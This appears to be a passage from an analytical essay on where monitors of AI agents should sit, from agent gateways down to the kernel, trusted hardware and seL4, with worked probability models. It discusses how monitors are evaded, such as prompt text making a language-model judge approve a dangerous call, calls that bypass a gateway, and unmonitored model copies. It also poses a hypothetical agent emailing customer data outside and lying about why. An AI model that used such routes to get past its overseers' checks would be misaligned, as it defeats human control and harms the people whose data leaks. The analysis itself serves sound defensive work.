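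AgentKernel combines a judge of meaning with enforcement by the operating system. It sits between the agent and the ordinary kernel, labels incoming content by source, and uses rules and a small language model to filter out suspicious instructions. It also tracks where the agent's memories came from. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel works out which permissions the developer, the operator and the current context all allow, and the ordinary kernel then restricts the tool's system calls accordingly. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, but their paper has no section on measurements. They allow an operator to install AgentKernel as a library, provided the agent has no other route to its models, tools and storage. By Son's argument, a library inside the agent's own process couldn't guarantee that.

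Governed MCP, Son's gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, provides the most informative test of judgement. For each tool call, the gateway compares how strongly its language model favours the answers "Safe" and "Dangerous". With the model, the gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without it, the gateway stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls. In one miss that Son describes, a command that would have hidden every file in a website's directory looked like routine renaming, so the gateway approved it.

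AARM is a specification for products of this kind, so it has no detection rate. It sorts actions by the information needed to judge them. Some are always forbidden, such as deleting a production database. For others, context can make a normally allowed action wrong or a normally forbidden one right. If the context doesn't show whether an action should be allowed, the monitor suspends it until more information is available or a person decides. Errico concludes that a kernel monitor alone can enforce only the absolute prohibitions, and forbids vendors to claim compliance if they rely only on one.

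| System | Where the monitor sits | What it observes | What it assumes sound | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues | Inside the Linux kernel | Processes and ordinary files | The kernel, eBPF and the hardware | Expected chain found in 120 of 120 runs |
| PunkGo, by Zhang | An ordinary program | Actions that agents submit | Its own code, the hardware, and no hostile administrator | Five properties tested, and all held |
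| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | Between the agent and the operating system | Inputs, memories and tool calls, with system calls as a backstop | Its own services and the ordinary kernel's enforcement | Security analysis |
| Governed MCP, by Son | Inside the kernel of Anima OS | Tool names and arguments | The kernel, the hardware and the language model | 30 of 37 dangerous calls stopped |
| AARM, by Errico | A gateway, a library, the kernel or the agent vendor's system | Depends on the position | Its own components, the operating system, the network and the hardware | A specification |

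None of these designs checks the operating system's kernel while it runs. Errico, Cui and colleagues, and Son explicitly assume that the kernel is sound or exclude attacks on it. Zhang excludes attackers with administrator rights, who could stop PunkGo and rebuild its log. Zou and colleagues' design can keep an agent's identity key in protected hardware, out of reach of a compromised operating system, but this doesn't protect the enforcement of system calls.

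Their chains therefore stop one step above the hardware, so an operator who installs one of these systems by itself gets no evidence from it that the kernel is sound. That limit is reasonable for a research project. An operator could add measured start-up and a tool like LKIM underneath, or begin with a platform like Omega, which ties its policy check to a hardware root.

### An email the agent should not have sent

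Suppose a user asks the agent on the example server to summarise third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database, which is on another machine, and then emails customers' personal details to someone at a different company. The case follows one of Errico's examples. The agent has permission to query the database and send email, so neither action is forbidden by itself.

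| Layer | What it observes | Could it judge the email? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring service | The request, the query, the recipient and the text | Yes, if it also keeps a history of the session |
| Kernel | Connections to the database and the mail server, and the encrypted data that passes through them | No, because a proper email would produce the same events |
| Hypervisor | The virtual machine's memory and network packets | Only after reconstructing the data of both the kernel and the agent's software |
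| Firmware | Hardware events, and usually nothing that concerns the email | No |
| Security processor | Hashes of the software that started on Monday | No, because the hashes are the same before and after the email |
| Silicon | Individual instructions and memory accesses | No |

The kernel's difficulty can be stated exactly. Let $f(a)$ be everything a layer observes about an action $a$, and let $g$ be any rule that turns those observations into a verdict. If $a$ is the improper email and $b$ is a proper one that looks the same from that layer, then

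$$f(a)=f(b)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(a))=g(f(b))$$

Any rule that blocks the improper email also blocks the proper one, because the observations don't contain the information that distinguishes the two.

In practice, an email containing a customer list may be longer than one containing a sales summary, so a size limit would catch some leaks, but it would also block long reports and miss short lists. The kernel can also read the text in the agent's memory before encryption. Cui and colleagues describe another system, AgentSight, that uses eBPF to capture an agent's unencrypted exchanges with its language model. It matches them to system events by timing, process and content, and a second language model interprets the result. This recovers some of the meaning, but AgentSight still depends on knowledge of how the agent's software handles its data, so the semantic gap recurs one level up.

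If the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor can't read its memory because it is encrypted. This encryption keeps the cloud provider from spying on the agent, but it also prevents the provider's monitor from examining what the agent does.

The monitoring service is in the best position to judge this email. One of Errico's sample rules would block it, because the rule forbids email to outside addresses once a session has read personal data. To apply the rule, the service needs the recipient's address, a list of the company's own addresses and a record of what the agent has read. But the outside recipient may be the company's auditor, who is entitled to the data, and the session may contain no evidence of this. The service would then have to suspend the email and ask someone.

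### An intact monitor and a correct one

A monitor is intact if its code and settings are the ones the operator installed, and correct if its verdicts match what the operator wants. Lower layers can provide good evidence that a monitor is intact, but they can't show that it is correct, because they lack the information needed to check its verdicts. If the monitoring service approves the email that sends customers' details to the outside company, every report from the layers below can still be true.

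An attacker may not need to alter the monitor. If the monitor uses a language model, text in a tool call might cause the model to classify the call as harmless. The program and the model's weights stay the same, so their hashes do too.

The two kinds of failure can be compared with a simple calculation. Let $t$ be the chance that an attacker controls the monitor, and let $e$ be the share of harmful actions that an intact monitor approves. If a captured monitor approves everything, the share of harmful actions that get through is

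$$t+(1-t)e$$

Son's gateway missed 7 of 37 dangerous calls, which gives an estimate of 0.19 for $e$. If $t$ is again 2 per cent, about 20.5 per cent of harmful actions get through. If better protection from below cuts $t$ to 0.1 per cent, that share falls only to 19.0 per cent. Halving the monitor's error rate instead, with $t$ still at 2 per cent, lowers it to 11.3 per cent.

The calculation understates the value of protection, because an attacker who controls the monitor can time a wrong verdict to do the most damage. With only 37 dangerous calls, the data are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 9 to 34 per cent. Even at 9 per cent, wrong verdicts would let through several times as many harmful actions as tampering would. An operator with a monitor like this one would probably gain more from improving the monitor's accuracy than from adding another layer beneath it.

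This problem affects every view about where the chain of monitors should end. Guillotine's detector is a black box, and the HP Labs co-processor checks whether firmware follows an expected path but doesn't check whether its settings are the ones the operator wants.

### Simple rules below, judgement above

Engineers who favour low-level monitors can reply that the kernel doesn't need to understand emails. It should enforce a few simple rules that are hard to bypass, and a component above it should make the decisions that require judgment. Errico recommends this division, with a kernel monitor as a backstop for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on connecting to known malicious addresses. AgentKernel uses a similar division.

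The reply is right about rules that refer only to things the kernel can observe. For example, the kernel can enforce "This program must not read that file" however persuasive the text in a prompt is. But such rules cover only part of the danger. Without the language model, the rules in Son's gateway missed most of the dangerous calls, even though they had access to the tools' names and arguments, and a monitor that observes only system calls has less information than that.

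A kernel rule could capture more of the context, for example by forbidding any process that has read customer data from making outside connections. Cui and colleagues want to explore this kind of enforcement in future versions of Agent-Warden. In the email case, the current version would miss the data both arriving and leaving, because both happen over the network. If it did follow network connections, the agent's process would stay marked after reading a single customer record, and the kernel would keep blocking its outside email, including messages that had nothing to do with customers. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may link unrelated events.

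Simple rules are more useful for making sure that everything reaches the judge. The kernel can't determine whether an email is proper, but it can stop the agent from connecting to anything except a gateway that reads the recipient and the text, because that rule refers only to programs and addresses. The rule helps to meet Anderson's second requirement, that a reference monitor must always be invoked, and leaves the decision to a component that has the information to make it. But the rule has to cover every route. Son claimed that all 123 paths in Anima OS passed through the gateway, then withdrew the claim after finding the six system calls that bypass it.

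### Asking the watched software to explain itself

Another way to close the gap is to have the agent's software report what it is doing and why. Errico's library does this from inside the agent's software, where it has access to the user's original request, the conversation and, if the software exposes it, the model's reasoning. A monitor in the kernel could receive the same information instead of having to infer the purpose of a connection from addresses and sizes.

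But the explanation comes from the software under suspicion, which makes this self-monitoring. Jain and colleagues describe similar attempts with virtual machines, in which a hypervisor places reporting code inside the watched system and protects that code from tampering. Most of these techniques still relied on the watched kernel to give the reporting code accurate information. The HP Labs co-processor could rely on messages from the firmware it watched because an attacker's first diversion would trigger a revealing message. By contrast, an agent can give a false reason for an email without doing anything that would expose it.

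An explanation is more useful if the monitor can check it without trusting its source. Jain and colleagues discuss InkTag, a system in which an application requests that an untrusted operating system load a file into memory and also reports the request to the hypervisor. The operating system must then report which change to memory fulfils that request. The hypervisor checks that the change affects the right part of memory and that the contents match stored hashes, so a false report from the operating system fails the check.

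InkTag needs a trusted application to specify the intended result. In the email case, the user could do this. If the user's request reaches the monitoring service without passing through the agent's software, the service can check whether the email's recipient is on the leadership team. If the agent claims that the outside company needed the data for the summary, the service could verify that claim rather than accept it as evidence.

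Kernel records can help with some of this checking. Zhang suggests comparing the actions that agents report to PunkGo with the system calls they make, but notes that matching the two is a research problem of its own. A successful comparison would reveal an agent that made a connection without reporting it, but not one that truthfully reported the email and lied about the reason, because the kernel's record would be consistent with the report.

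### Where a monitor runs and what it observes

Son's gateway is a partial exception to the trade-off. It runs in the kernel but still receives the names and arguments of tool calls, because Anima OS handles those calls in the kernel, whereas an ordinary system leaves them to programs above it. What a monitor observes depends on where it intercepts the agent's actions, which may differ from the privilege level at which it runs.

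Moving the judge into the kernel has drawbacks. With the seven-billion-parameter model that Son used, the gateway can check only about 2.8 tool calls a second, and it blocks every call if the model is unavailable. The model also becomes part of the trusted computing base, but Son's design does not cover the threat of a maliciously trained model. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, which nobody can do with a language model of that size. The gateway's check also receives only the tool call and the agent's identity, not the user's request, so it might approve the email to the outside company even though it can read the address.

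A gateway on another machine can be protected from the agent and still interpret its actions, with no need for a language model in the kernel. Errico rates a gateway "high" for both resistance to bypass and its view of what actions mean, provided that the network sends all tool calls through it. The gateway doesn't automatically receive the user's request either, so somebody has to supply it. The company's mail server has similar advantages, because it needs the recipient's address to deliver the email and the agent can't change its records without breaking into it. Checking outgoing email there would probably do more to prevent this leak than adding another monitor beneath the kernel.

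## Second point of difference: whether lower layers deserve more trust

A mail server that checks outgoing email depends on its own kernel, firmware and processor, just as the monitoring service does. Wherever the operator runs the check, much of the evidence that nobody has altered it comes from the layers beneath. Engineers who end the chain of oversight in hardware expect that evidence to become more reliable with each layer down. Sceptics think each lower layer is open to the same doubt and is harder to inspect.

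Both sides could accept the same test. Suppose the operator installs a new monitor beneath the kernel, with full control over everything above it, and suppose for now that no monitor in the chain ever misses a compromise. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed used to need the kernel and now needs the new monitor. If attackers compromise the kernel in a given year with probability $k$ and the new monitor with probability $b$, the operator gains only if

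$$b<k$$

If the two are equal, the operator gains nothing, and if $b$ is larger, the machine is less safe than before. Engineers usually expect $b$ to be smaller because lower layers contain less code, have fewer interfaces and change less often, and a small layer may be simple enough for a formal proof.

### Less code

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three faults per 1,000 lines of code. If this holds, a layer with less code has fewer faults for an attacker to find.

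Linux is very large, as the title of Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) indicates. *Lines by C vs Rust*, by daroc (2026), an editor at the Linux news site LWN, leaves out blank lines and comments and counts 19.2 million lines of C in version 6.19. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers build into larger chips, is at the other extreme. Bryankel's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, puts the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 per cent of them for cryptography and key handling.

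| Layer | Example | Size | Year of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Linux 6.19 | 19.2 million lines of C | 2026 |
| Kernel, reduced to a minimum | seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 lines | 2026 |
| Hypervisor | Xen | About 230,000 lines | 2012 |
| Firmware | Coreboot | About 232,000 lines | 2013 |
| Root of trust in silicon | Caliptra 2.1 | 1,640,145 logic gates | 2025 |

The hypervisor and firmware counts are more than ten years old, so they give only a rough idea of present sizes, and nobody can convert gates into lines of code. Still, the table supports the claim about Linux and anything beneath it. By Heiser's rule, 19.2 million lines would contain between 19,000 and 58,000 faults. That range exaggerates the danger to a single server, because the server never loads most of the drivers and most faults are no use to an attacker.

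The firmware is about as large as the hypervisor above it, and each is about twenty times larger than seL4, so the table doesn't support the broader claim that code shrinks at every step.

### Fewer interfaces and fewer changes

An attacker can exploit a fault only if they can reach it. A TPM responds only to a fixed set of commands, such as those for storing keys and recording measurements, while Linux handles requests from every program on the server and packets from the network. This more limited access is a good reason to expect fewer break-ins in lower layers, but a small, simple kernel can still have serious flaws. Heiser mentions critical vulnerabilities in three commercial products with small kernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

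Adding a monitor can also create a new interface. The connection that Copilot's add-in card uses to read the kernel's memory also allows writing, so an attacker who took over the card could change the kernel it was supposed to check.

Software changes often, whereas the circuits in a chip don't change after manufacture. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 sets of changes in one release of Linux from 2,141 developers, 333 of whom had never contributed before. Any of these changes could introduce a fault.

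A component that nobody can change keeps the faults it started with. If a researcher discovers a security flaw in Linux, the operator can install a corrected version the same day, while a flaw in the silicon may last as long as the server. Chip makers partly avoid this by putting some of the chip's behaviour into firmware that they can update, but then the lower layer changes too. A layer that rarely changes therefore deserves more trust mostly when somebody examined it thoroughly before it shipped.

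### What the proof of seL4 establishes

The most thorough examination of any kernel so far is probably the proof of seL4, which the research group Trustworthy Systems created and which is now an open-source project. seL4 is a microkernel. It keeps only the functions that need the processor's privileged mode, and leaves file systems, network software and drivers to ordinary programs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes the main results, not all of which cover every type of processor:

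- Functional correctness. The kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification says and does nothing else.
- Binary correctness. The machine code does what the C code says. Nobody then has to trust the compiler, which answers Thompson's objection for this one program.
- Security. The specification prevents an application from altering another's data, interfering with its resources or learning its information without authorisation.

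Together these rule out whole classes of common programming errors. They don't show that the specification contains everything a user might want, because nobody can formally prove that a specification matches informal wishes.

The team completed the first proof of functional correctness in July 2009. According to Heiser, the proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems estimates that the whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

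For now, a full proof like seL4's is realistic only for a layer designed to be tiny. Heiser says that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a hypervisor of 230,000 lines would take more than 700 times the effort of seL4, or about 8,000 person-years. Dividing the hypervisor into separate modules would reduce that, and so might language models that write proofs, which researchers are now trying on large industrial systems.

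The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that:

- the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it
- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound initial state
- no other device overwrites the kernel's memory, which an add-in card like Copilot's could do
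- the model includes every channel through which information can leak, which the foundation knows to be false for timing

Heiser adds that the verification covers only single-core configurations, and that "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or somebody makes it misbehave by physical means.

The kernel's history suggests that the list correctly identifies where defects occur. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The Foundation's *seL4 News* describes version 17.0.0, released in the second half of 2026, which corrects more problems outside the proofs, a number of which the AI company Anthropic had reported. Writing new proofs also reveals old mistakes, and the Foundation's *seL4 Version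 16.0.0 Release* (2026) traces several corrections to work on extending verification to another configuration.

seL4's clean record is weaker evidence than its proof. Fifteen years without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly chance of failure as high as 18 per cent. We can expect a much lower chance for seL4 because the proof rules out the errors, subject to a short list of assumptions.

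On the example server, seL4 could reverse the usual order of trust, because the kernel would have a proof but the firmware and processor beneath it would not. A monitor in that firmware might then be more likely to fail than the kernel it watched, in which case it would not pass the test $b<k$.

The operator couldn't simply replace Linux with seL4, because seL4 has no file system or network software of its own. It would be more practical to run Linux and the agent in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with the monitoring service in a separate compartment. This would confine a fault in Linux to the agent's side. However, the limit to one core is serious for a server, and the monitoring service itself would still have no proof.

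### What a trusted execution environment proves

Even a proved kernel depends on the hardware, so much recent work on AI governance has examined what the hardware can establish by itself. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written in June during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) examines trusted execution environments. She hopes an AI company could use them to prove to an auditor that every request passes through its safety filters and logging, without letting the auditor read anyone's conversations.

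A trusted execution environment can provide part of that proof. Its signed report shows that a particular program started unaltered on a genuine chip, and its isolation and encryption are meant to keep the owner of the machine from reading the program's data. This assumes that the hardware works. Gloria Z calls the first part "deployment integrity" and explains how much it leaves to the software and to the people who check it:

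- The program may be unaltered and still do the wrong thing. If it sends all its data to another server, the report is accurate and the privacy is gone.
- The measurement may omit something that affects the program's behaviour, such as a setting supplied at start-up.
- An attacker may change the software after launch, which the launch measurement can't reveal.
- The published source code may not be what produced the running program. An auditor can check this only if the build gives the same result every time, or by trusting whoever built it.

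An audit of a real AI service found problems of the second kind. Before WhatsApp launched a feature that summarises encrypted messages inside trusted execution environments, its owner Meta had security auditors examine the design. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that undermined the feature's privacy, all of which Meta has corrected. The auditors warn that every unmeasured input and every missing check can become a vulnerability. Even if the chips worked as designed, they could fail to protect users if the measurement left out something that affects security.

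The gap that matters most to an auditor is between one virtual machine and the whole data centre. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine that runs a different model without any monitoring, and the first one's report would look the same. Gloria Z gives an example with 10,000 graphics processors that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the owner secretly uses 1 per cent of them, the time to reach $10^{24}$ operations, a threshold in a treaty that the institute has proposed, is

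$$\frac{10^{24}}{100\times10^{15}}=10^{7}\text{ seconds}$$

or a little under four months. The operator of the example server has a smaller version of the problem. A perfect report about the monitoring service doesn't show that the agent has no second copy running somewhere else, unmonitored. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor must always be invoked is therefore one that this evidence can't establish.

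Gloria Z sorts the problems by how likely they are to be solved. Most have known remedies. Engineers can find and correct software bugs, outdated versions, incomplete measurements, and even attacks through physical access or unintended leaks, one after another. Other fixes, such as repeatable builds, open chip designs, and processors that give up some speed for security, need money and determination. She sees no settled solution for accounting for all the computing in a data centre, or for the reliance on chip makers to create and certify keys.

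Gloria Z calls the security problems "numerous and fixable". That seems a fair forecast for the technology, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide this year, because an attacker needs only one unfixed fault. She herself considers today's hardware unacceptably vulnerable for a treaty between states. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers have barely examined many of the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on.

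### Whether hardware is harder to audit than Linux

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Anyone can read Linux's source code, but users can't inspect the design, manufacture or supply chain of most processors. A government could send an auditor into the factory, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Without a way to check the hardware, she argues, the arrangement only moves trust to the company that made the hardware.

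A reader who commented on the post took nearly the opposite view and expects Linux to be harder to audit than the chip, because its design is far more complex. Fixing a chip after it leaves the factory requires an expensive recall, as when Intel had to replace faulty Pentium processors, so chip designers have a strong reason to keep their designs manageable that Linux developers lack. The reader also doubts that openness matters much, since a law could require chip makers to show their designs to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement.

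The reader and Gloria Z are partly talking about different tasks. The reader is comparing how hard two designs are to understand once an expert has them. The reader has a reasonable argument, at least for the small part of a processor that handles security, although chips also run updatable firmware, which weakens the point about restraint. Gloria Z is asking how someone without the maker's cooperation could know that the chip in the server matches any design at all. An auditor can check software by rebuilding the program and comparing the result, but a customer has no equivalent check for a finished chip that they could do at a desk.

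The confidentiality agreement works for an operator who would accept the experts' word. It would do little for rival governments, since each would expect the other's experts to report whatever suited them.

Published research has found faults in trusted execution environments from more than one maker, some of which exposed the data that the hardware was supposed to protect. Physical access makes attacks easier. Gloria Z explains that this hardware was originally meant to stop software attacks, including those by an administrator with full control of the operating system, and that data centres use cameras and locked cages to guard against intruders. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* likewise lists the physical security of its data centres among the things it relies on.

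That division of labour works for an operator who fears a hacked kernel and trusts the cloud provider's staff. It fails if the suspect owns the building that houses the hardware, as is normal under a treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against physical tampering as an open problem and calls for protection that can withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Whether a chip deserves more trust than the kernel can therefore depend on the attacker.

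### The maker's signing key

Even if a chip has no flaws, the appraiser still has to trust the chip's maker. The appraiser accepts a signed report because a certificate links the signing key to a company such as AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Anyone who held a chip's key, or could get a false key certified, could forge a report without having the chip. The forged report would have a valid signature and the expected measurements for software that never ran.

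The key's security depends on the company's procedures, its staff and its ability to resist a government that asks for a favour, so less code and fewer interfaces don't help here. In this respect, the chain of oversight that was supposed to end in hardware still depends on an institution.

A stolen key can also make many servers fail at once. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a compromised root of trust. If the failures are independent, the operator should expect about one compromised server a year, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. If 0.1 per cent is instead the yearly chance that somebody steals a key that can authenticate reports from all the servers, then nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year every report is worthless. The average number of compromised servers is the same in both cases, but the operator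 has other servers to rely on only if the failures are independent.

Gloria Z suggests using keys from several parties and making fraudulent reports easier to notice. She also lists a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing irregularities, so the maker doesn't have to create a secret and put it on the chip. She presents none of these as a settled answer.

### What open designs change

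Two projects publish the design of a hardware root of trust. OpenTitan is a complete small chip, and Caliptra is a block that goes inside a larger one. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes OpenTitan as the first open-source root of trust in silicon. A buyer can inspect the design, choose between suppliers or have the chip manufactured independently. Owners can also take control of the chip so they don't need the supplier's signature for each update. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022. Bryankel says that outside firms formally verify each release and that the project publishes its code and test results.

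This lets the reader audit the designs without a confidentiality agreement, and rival parties can each hire their own experts. It has already produced some results. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes laboratory tests on finished OpenTitan chips, which led to several measures to harden the design. The German institute worked with the design teams, so the evaluation was not entirely independent. Google also reports more than 40,000 tests every night. But nothing published for the whole of either chip design matches the proof of seL4.

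A published design also doesn't show that a factory followed it. Gloria Z, who is enthusiastic about both projects, says manufacture and supply remain quite opaque.

The projects have also begun to reduce dependence on the maker's key. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry body that hosts Caliptra, announced a conference talk on a specification that would let data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates. Each certificate request ties the new key to the chip's existing attested identity. The operator would presumably still have to trust the maker once, at enrolment, but not for every report after that. The alliance expects open roots of trust such as Caliptra to adopt the specification.

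A server rented in 2026 may not have a root of trust with an open design. OpenTitan says that production of its chips began in February 2025 and that they were first deployed, in Chromebook laptops, in March 2026. That same month, Google said it expected to deploy the chips in its data centres later in the year. Caliptra's progress is harder to judge. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" without naming products, though Google Cloud lists Caliptra among the components of its own hardware.

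### A model of three layers

The arguments so far concern how likely each layer is to fail. A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows how much that likelihood matters.

Suppose that in a given year attackers compromise the monitoring service with probability $s=10\%$, the kernel with probability $k=2\%$, and the base, meaning everything beneath the kernel, with probability $b=0.1\%$. The kernel watches the service and the base watches the kernel, and each watcher misses a share $m=10\%$ of the compromises it should catch. A compromise goes undetected if

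- attackers hold the base, which nothing watches, or
- the base is sound, attackers hold the kernel, and the base misses it, or
- the base and the kernel are sound, attackers hold the service, and the kernel misses it.

Adding these gives

$$U=b+(1-b)\bigl[km+(1-k)sm\bigr]$$

$$U=0.001+0.999\times(0.02\times0.1+0.98\times0.10\times0.1)\approx0.0128$$

or about 1.3 per cent. If nobody watched anything, every compromise would go undetected, and the chance of at least one would be

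$$1-0.90\times0.98\times0.999\approx0.119$$

or 11.9 per cent. With perfect watchers, $m=0$ and only the base's own 0.1 per cent remains. No amount of watching from above the base can reduce that part.

A less reliable base changes the picture:

| Yearly chance that attackers compromise the base | No watching | Watchers miss 10% | Perfect watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.9% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
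| 1% | 12.7% | 2.2% | 1% |
| 2% | 13.6% | 3.2% | 2% |
| 5% | 16.2% | 6.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 20.6% | 11.1% | 10% |

If the base has a 10 per cent risk and the watchers miss 10 per cent of problems, the operator is slightly worse off than one with a perfect base and kernel but an unwatched service. The second operator faces only the service's own 10 per cent risk.

Even so, watching lowers the risk in every row. The apparent conflict with the test at the start arises because the table assumes that the base is present with or without watching. Every server has firmware and a processor, and the operator depends on them whether or not they check the kernel. Using them as watchers therefore requires no extra trust, provided that the checking adds no new weakness.

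Adding a new layer is different. Without a base in the model, nothing watches the kernel, and the chance of an undetected compromise is

$$k+(1-k)sm=0.02+0.98\times0.10\times0.1=0.0298$$

An operator who adds a watcher beneath the kernel gets below 2.98 per cent only if $b$ is less than about 1.8 per cent. This condition is slightly stricter than $b<k$ because the new watcher also misses some compromises. Adding a hypervisor as unreliable as the kernel would therefore raise the figure slightly above 2.98 per cent.

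The operator can also use the model to decide what to improve. With the original numbers, about three quarters of the remaining risk comes from compromises of the service that the kernel misses. Halving the base's risk lowers the total only from 1.28 to 1.23 per cent, while halving the watchers' miss rate lowers it to 0.69 per cent. If the base's risk is 2 per cent, the base accounts for most of the total, so a better root of trust helps more than a better kernel check.

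These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the three break-ins are independent, which leaves out common-cause failures such as a corrupt compiler that built all three layers. The second is that a watcher's chance of missing a compromise is the same for every attacker. An attacker who studies the watchers first will escape detection more often, and if that raises the miss rate to 50 per cent, the undetected risk rises to 6.0 per cent. The third is that a detected compromise does no harm, but an agent can delete a company's backups before anyone reads the alarm.

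The yearly chance of compromise is hardest to estimate for the base. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no higher than 0.1 per cent, an operator would need about 3,000 machine-years without a compromise. A cloud provider with 3,000 servers accumulates that many in a year, but because nothing monitors the base, its records would look just as clean if attackers had controlled some of those machines all along. The estimate therefore has to come from what people know about the base's design, its manufacture and whoever keeps its keys.
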